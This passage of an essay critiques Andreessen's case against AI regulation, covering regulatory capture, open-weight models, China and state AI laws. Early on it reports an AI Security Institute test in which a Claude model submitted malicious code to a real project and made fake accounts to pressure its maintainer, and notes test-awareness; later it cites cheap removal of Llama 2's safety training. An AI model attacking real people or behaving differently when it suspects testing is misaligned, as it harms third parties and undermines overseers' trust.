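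Jacobs noticed that the essay contradicts itself, describing AI tutors and assistants as "infinitely compassionate" and then insisting a few pages later that AI is only code and wants nothing. Andreessen's argument from moral reasoning depends on some version of both claims. Fluent discussion of ethics can't restrain a model that has nothing like a motive. But if the model's moral views do guide what it does, it has acquired something like a motive through training, and different training could give it a worse one.

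A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showed how much a model's behavior can differ from what it says about morality. In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

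The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how researchers then replayed the scenario. In some runs they told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When they asked the model about the situation separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Apparently it could make the right moral judgement and still act against it. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

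Newer Claude models attacked less often, which may mean that better training works. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. The incident was also far from a machine trying to take over the world, since the model was doing an exercise that people had set up, without its normal protections. But Andreessen offered moral reasoning as evidence of safety in 2023, and this model's moral reasoning was poor evidence that it was safe.

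### Cults and airstrikes

In the essay, Andreessen also traces the fear to Prometheus and *Frankenstein* and says that "AI risk" has turned into a cult. He places it in a Western tradition of sects that expect the world to end, and cites the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family to show that cults can become violent.

The long record of failed doomsday predictions is a good reason to be sceptical of a new one, but it can't settle the matter, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The comparison with sects also leaves out the reasons people give. Bengio sets out premises that readers can dispute, rather than asking them to accept a revelation as a prophet would. Some AI safety groups may well be insular and too sure of themselves, but their members could still be right about AI.

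The charge of violence rests mainly on Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

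Andreessen left out that the airstrikes were a last resort for states enforcing an international agreement. He also listed "nuclear war" among the restrictions that believers in AI risk were arguing for, when Yudkowsky had argued for accepting some risk of it. That is still an extraordinary proposal, and it makes sense only to someone nearly certain that the alternative is extinction. Even Jacobs called Yudkowsky "about as out-there as you can get", and the extinction statement doesn't mention bans or bombing.

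### The physicists and the bomb

Some of the people who warn about AI helped invent it, so Andreessen also has to explain why their expertise shouldn't decide the question. In the essay he repeats John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He suggests that AI researchers who announce that their work may end the world are doing the same, and advises readers to watch what they do instead of what they say.

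In the conversation with Fridman, he widened this into his complaint about scientists' moral judgement. In *John von Neumann wanted to start World War III*, he says theologians or philosophers would argue such questions better. That is hard to believe given one of the books he and Fridman mentioned, Neven Sesardić's *When Reason Goes on Holiday* (2016), which is about the terrible political judgement of eminent philosophers. In the debate with Harris, his examples of experts going beyond their field even included a moral philosopher who had briefly favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

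Andreessen's most useful example is von Neumann's call for a first strike, because the world war von Neumann thought inevitable never came. Yudkowsky's reasoning is similar, and anyone who proposes bombing data centres should have to explain why Yudkowsky's forecast deserves more confidence than von Neumann's did.

But von Neumann was forecasting what governments would do, which his mathematics did not qualify him to judge. When Bengio says that developers can't reliably control what a neural network learns, he is talking about his own subject. His expertise counts for less when he discusses how companies and states would respond to a dangerous system. The experts also disagree with one another. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and dismissed the fear of extinction as firmly as Andreessen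 did.

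## Whether safety rules would protect the largest companies

Bruce Yandle introduced the idea of Baptists and bootleggers in a 1983 article, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes what he found in 1976, when he went to work for a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics so that they would stop writing needlessly expensive rules, but many already knew quite a bit. More surprisingly, companies did not always object to the costly rules, and some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

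He concluded that everyone was getting something. His example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists get a day without legal drinking, bootleggers get a day without legal competitors, and regulators get a rule that is easy to administer. The Baptists are essential because politicians can repeat their reasons in public.

In the essay, Andreessen tells the story about national Prohibition instead. This example is weaker than Yandle's because, as Confino (2023) notes in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, historians generally date modern American organised crime to Prohibition, so the gangsters who profited most can hardly have brought it about. Andreessen also has the bootleggers win while the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong, whereas in Yandle's version both groups gain and the Baptists get the closed bars they asked for. Yandle's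 theory does not imply Andreessen's ending, which therefore needs separate evidence.

### From the theory to a cartel

Applied to AI, Andreessen's argument runs as follows:

1. People who sincerely fear AI supply a moral case for regulating it.
2. The large AI companies want rules that keep rivals out.
3. Those companies will shape what the rules say.
4. So regulation will produce a cartel that the government protects from startups and open-weight models.

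Andreessen's best evidence in 2023 was Sam Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, three weeks before the essay. Altman proposed requiring companies to get a licence and pass tests before releasing AI models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, and he wanted a new agency to oversee this. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. On a podcast that a16z sponsors, Andreessen said companies usually fight their regulators, but this time "the wolf is being invited into the henhouse".

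A licence can protect existing companies more than an ordinary safety rule does, because a newcomer can't sell anything until the agency approves. But Altman also said that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, as GeekWire (2023) reported. That focus would have spared most startups at first. But a startup would have needed a licence as soon as its models were good enough, which could have slowed its progress towards becoming a serious rival. IBM's witness at the same hearing asked instead for "precision regulation" of the uses of AI, so the large companies did not have a single plan. When Confino asked which "big companies" Andreessen meant, an a16z spokesperson declined to give examples.

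The third premise is the easiest to defend. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who realise how little they understand turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption. It adds that AI threatens many established groups, such as lawyers, health care and the media, which would also put pressure on an AI regulator. Rules that protected lawyers from AI would hurt OpenAI as well as its smaller rivals.

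### What a rule costs a small company

Suppose a safety law costs any company $5 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork, whatever its size. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first for a law that covers all companies and then for one that covers only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Law covers everyone | Law covers only large companies |
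|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $5 million | 100% | 0 |

Under the first law, a cost that uses up all of the smallest company's revenue is negligible for the largest. Startups also lack the staff to follow what lawmakers are doing. In a discussion of its "little tech" agenda, a16z pointed out that a company of a few engineers has no head of policy.

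The second law removes the problem for small companies, and New York chose this approach. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The startups Andreessen worries about pay nothing. Size is still an advantage among the companies the law covers, because the same compliance cost takes up ten times as large a share of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue as at one with $10 billion.

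Thresholds have a drawback, because companies can capture a law by getting themselves exempted from it, and an exempt company can still be dangerous. Andreessen's main example, the Dodd-Frank Act, illustrates this. He argues that big banks co-opted the 2010 American banking reform, and points out that they are now much larger. They did grow, though several had absorbed failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed. Very few new banks opened in the decade after it passed, which supports him, but low interest rates had also made banking less profitable. The law originally applied its stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks lobbied for a higher threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion for most of the requirements. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked for the change, held about $209 billion when it collapsed in March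 2023.

### Who profits from which rules

Even if every AI company that asks for regulation is greedy, their warnings could be true. A fire-door manufacturer profits from fire codes, but fire is still a real danger. Andreessen accepts this in principle, writing that the Baptists, his term for sincere supporters of regulation, may be right and that attacking people's motives isn't enough. His theory is therefore a reason to read the text of a proposed law carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

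Many people who warn about AI also have no stake in the large companies. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. At the Senate hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, demanded to know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, which the company was keeping secret.

Andreessen writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger", and he counts universities and think tanks among the funders. Alan Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links to a Stanford project and found that researchers already employed there had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Researchers can exaggerate a danger to attract funding, but a research grant is worth much less than a protected market, and many AI researchers could earn more by joining the companies.

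By the same standard, Andreessen is a bootlegger for light regulation. Yandle allowed for this when he wrote that "reform is a burden for some and a relief for others". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by another economist, applies his theory to deregulation as well. In this version, people who sincerely believe in progress or free speech make the moral case for leaving AI alone, and investors in AI companies profit.

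Andreessen's investments would not all benefit from the same policy. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that a16z was among the firms buying shares in OpenAI, which would have gained from a cartel. Later that year a16z led an investment in Mistral, a French startup that publishes open-weight models. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models and would have suffered from a ban on doing so. Because Meta is one of the largest companies in the world, the dispute over open-weight models did not simply set small companies against large ones.

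When Ben Thompson brought up venture capitalists promoting their own investments, Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were of course "pure as the driven snow". He added that he avoided naming particular companies because his firm was regulated, according to Stratechery. The joke is fair, since nearly everyone who understands AI well has some interest in it, but the same defence applies equally to Altman.

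### Misuse and open-weight models

Andreessen accepts the risk of misuse, but argues that existing law covers it. He wrote that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal. But in 2023 many American states had no law against at least one such use, publishing a fake sexual image of an adult. Congress made it a crime in the Take It Down Act of 2025. This is the remedy Andreessen recommends, banning each new bad use when someone finds it.

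Criminal law is less useful against rare and enormous harms. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster, who hopes to enjoy the money, but it is less likely to deter someone trying to start a pandemic, who may not expect to survive it. Convicting that person afterwards also would not undo the deaths.

His other remedy is to use AI for defence. In the episode, according to TwinMind, he suggested developing broad-spectrum vaccines and using AI to hunt terrorists. Defence works best when a fix can spread faster than the attack. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within a day, even if many owners are slow to install it. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record. A broad vaccine prepared in advance would help a great deal, but someone has to pay for it before there is an epidemic. Jacobs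 asked who that would be, given Andreessen's hostility to government interference. In the essay, Andreessen does give governments this job, in partnership with private companies, and Jacobs suspected that he welcomes the state as long as it is a paying customer.

Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers "whatsoever" to open-source AI. Publishing a model's weights lets students and small companies build on it without anyone's permission, and lets outsiders study how it works. But the developer then can't withdraw the model or refuse service to someone who abuses it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

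A cheap way to remove safeguards matters only if the model can do serious harm without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, makes this point and argues that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning how much more damage someone could do with an open-weight model than with existing tools such as search engines. It adds that most studies had not measured this. This is a better defence of open models than Andreessen's, but it has to be checked again for each stronger model.

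His proposals to use AI for defense and to let developers release models openly also conflict. Defenders gain most from a powerful model if they get it before attackers do, so that they have time to find and repair weaknesses, but publishing the weights gives the model to both at the same time.

Andreessen's main practical objection is that nobody could enforce a ban. He writes that AI, unlike plutonium, consists of "math and code", and that stopping it would take a world government monitoring every computer. He is right about models that people have already downloaded. But few companies have enough chips to train the next leading model, so a law requiring tests before a model's release would require inspecting only those companies. Andreessen relied on the same scarcity of chips when he asked where an evil AGI would get its GPUs. In the interview with Thompson, he compared limits on chips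 to limits on plutonium, though he doubted the chip limits would contain China for long.

On the a16z-sponsored podcast he also called a ban on open-source AI an attack on free speech, because it would mean telling people "they can't write code and put it on the internet". American courts have treated source code as speech in some cases, but it is less clear that this protection extends to a trained model, which is a file of billions of numbers. A requirement to test a model before release would restrict much less than a ban.

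### China

A law in New York or Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, which is the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to restrict open weights. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk. In the episode, according to TwinMind, he said that China had published its plan to use AI for authoritarian control and was exporting surveillance technology through its Digital Silk Road programme. He thought China was about a year behind and feared that American regulation would give it the advantage.

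The argument is politically effective. Fortune (2023) reported in July Andreessen's observation that AI policy conversations in Washington change completely once someone mentions China, and officials start saying that "we need American A.I. to succeed". Competition with China is a real concern, but it also fits Yandle's theory well, because it gives AI companies a patriotic reason to ask for what they already want.

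Thompson asked whether the China argument conflicts with support for open-source models, which Chinese companies can also download. Andreessen said it does not, because Chinese spies have penetrated the American laboratories so thoroughly that they get "nightly" updates anyway. He offered this as an assumption, and if it is true, it weakens the China argument. A faster American laboratory would also speed up China, and a rule that slowed the laboratory would leave less to steal. It is also hard to see why China would then be a year behind, unless it lacked the chips or skills to use what it stole. Publishing the weights would also make them available to every Chinese startup, rather than only to the organisations that the spies choose to share them with.

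By 2026 American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The a16z Show, introducing an interview with Andreessen, described Chinese open-source models as months behind the American leaders at a fraction of the cost. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were using Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

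The report supports part of Andreessen's argument. He said on Conversations with Tyler in January 2024 that open source matters for national security, and the chairs want the United States to build up its own open models. But American regulation did not cause the shift, because no federal law stopped American companies from publishing their weights, and most of the leading ones kept their best models closed by choice. The chairs also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Andreessen's firm has a stake in this too, as an investor in Cursor's maker, which benefits from cheap models whoever supplies them.

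### Laws and lobbying since 2023

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 policy experts about how AI companies influence American policy. The experts expected regulatory capture, but they mostly feared it would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems lawmakers discuss, and ten raised academic capture, in which industry money shapes research. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often these forms of influence succeed, but what happened in the following years was closer to the experts' fear than to Andreessen's.

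SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was an early test of whether large companies would support safety rules as a barrier against startups. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did a16z, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

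Altman changed his position as well. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. By then, Andreessen's firm, a16z, had made a joint statement on AI policy with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, according to the Ben & Marc Show's *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*.

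In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political groups starting with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Andreessen could point to Anthropic as the bootlegger he had predicted, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge against "certain AI companies" on a16z's podcast (*David Sacks*, 2025). But most of the big companies' money and effort, like Andreessen's, went into resisting rules.

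The state laws that passed look little like the cartel he described. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws, including New York's, makes a startup apply for a licence. The audits could burden a company that has just grown large enough to need them, so if the effect Andreessen fears appears, it will probably be in Illinois.

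Andreessen's prediction about licensing remains untested because Congress never adopted Altman's proposal. He can reasonably say that he and others prevented a cartel by fighting the general licensing system that would have created it. But that defence does not apply to the laws legislators did write, which exempt small companies and which his allies also fought.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic fits his theory better, at least on who writes the rules, since Andreessen said a large AI company would draft its own regulation. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates, however, complained that it was too weak and required too little of companies like Anthropic, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model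 only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the companies' outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.
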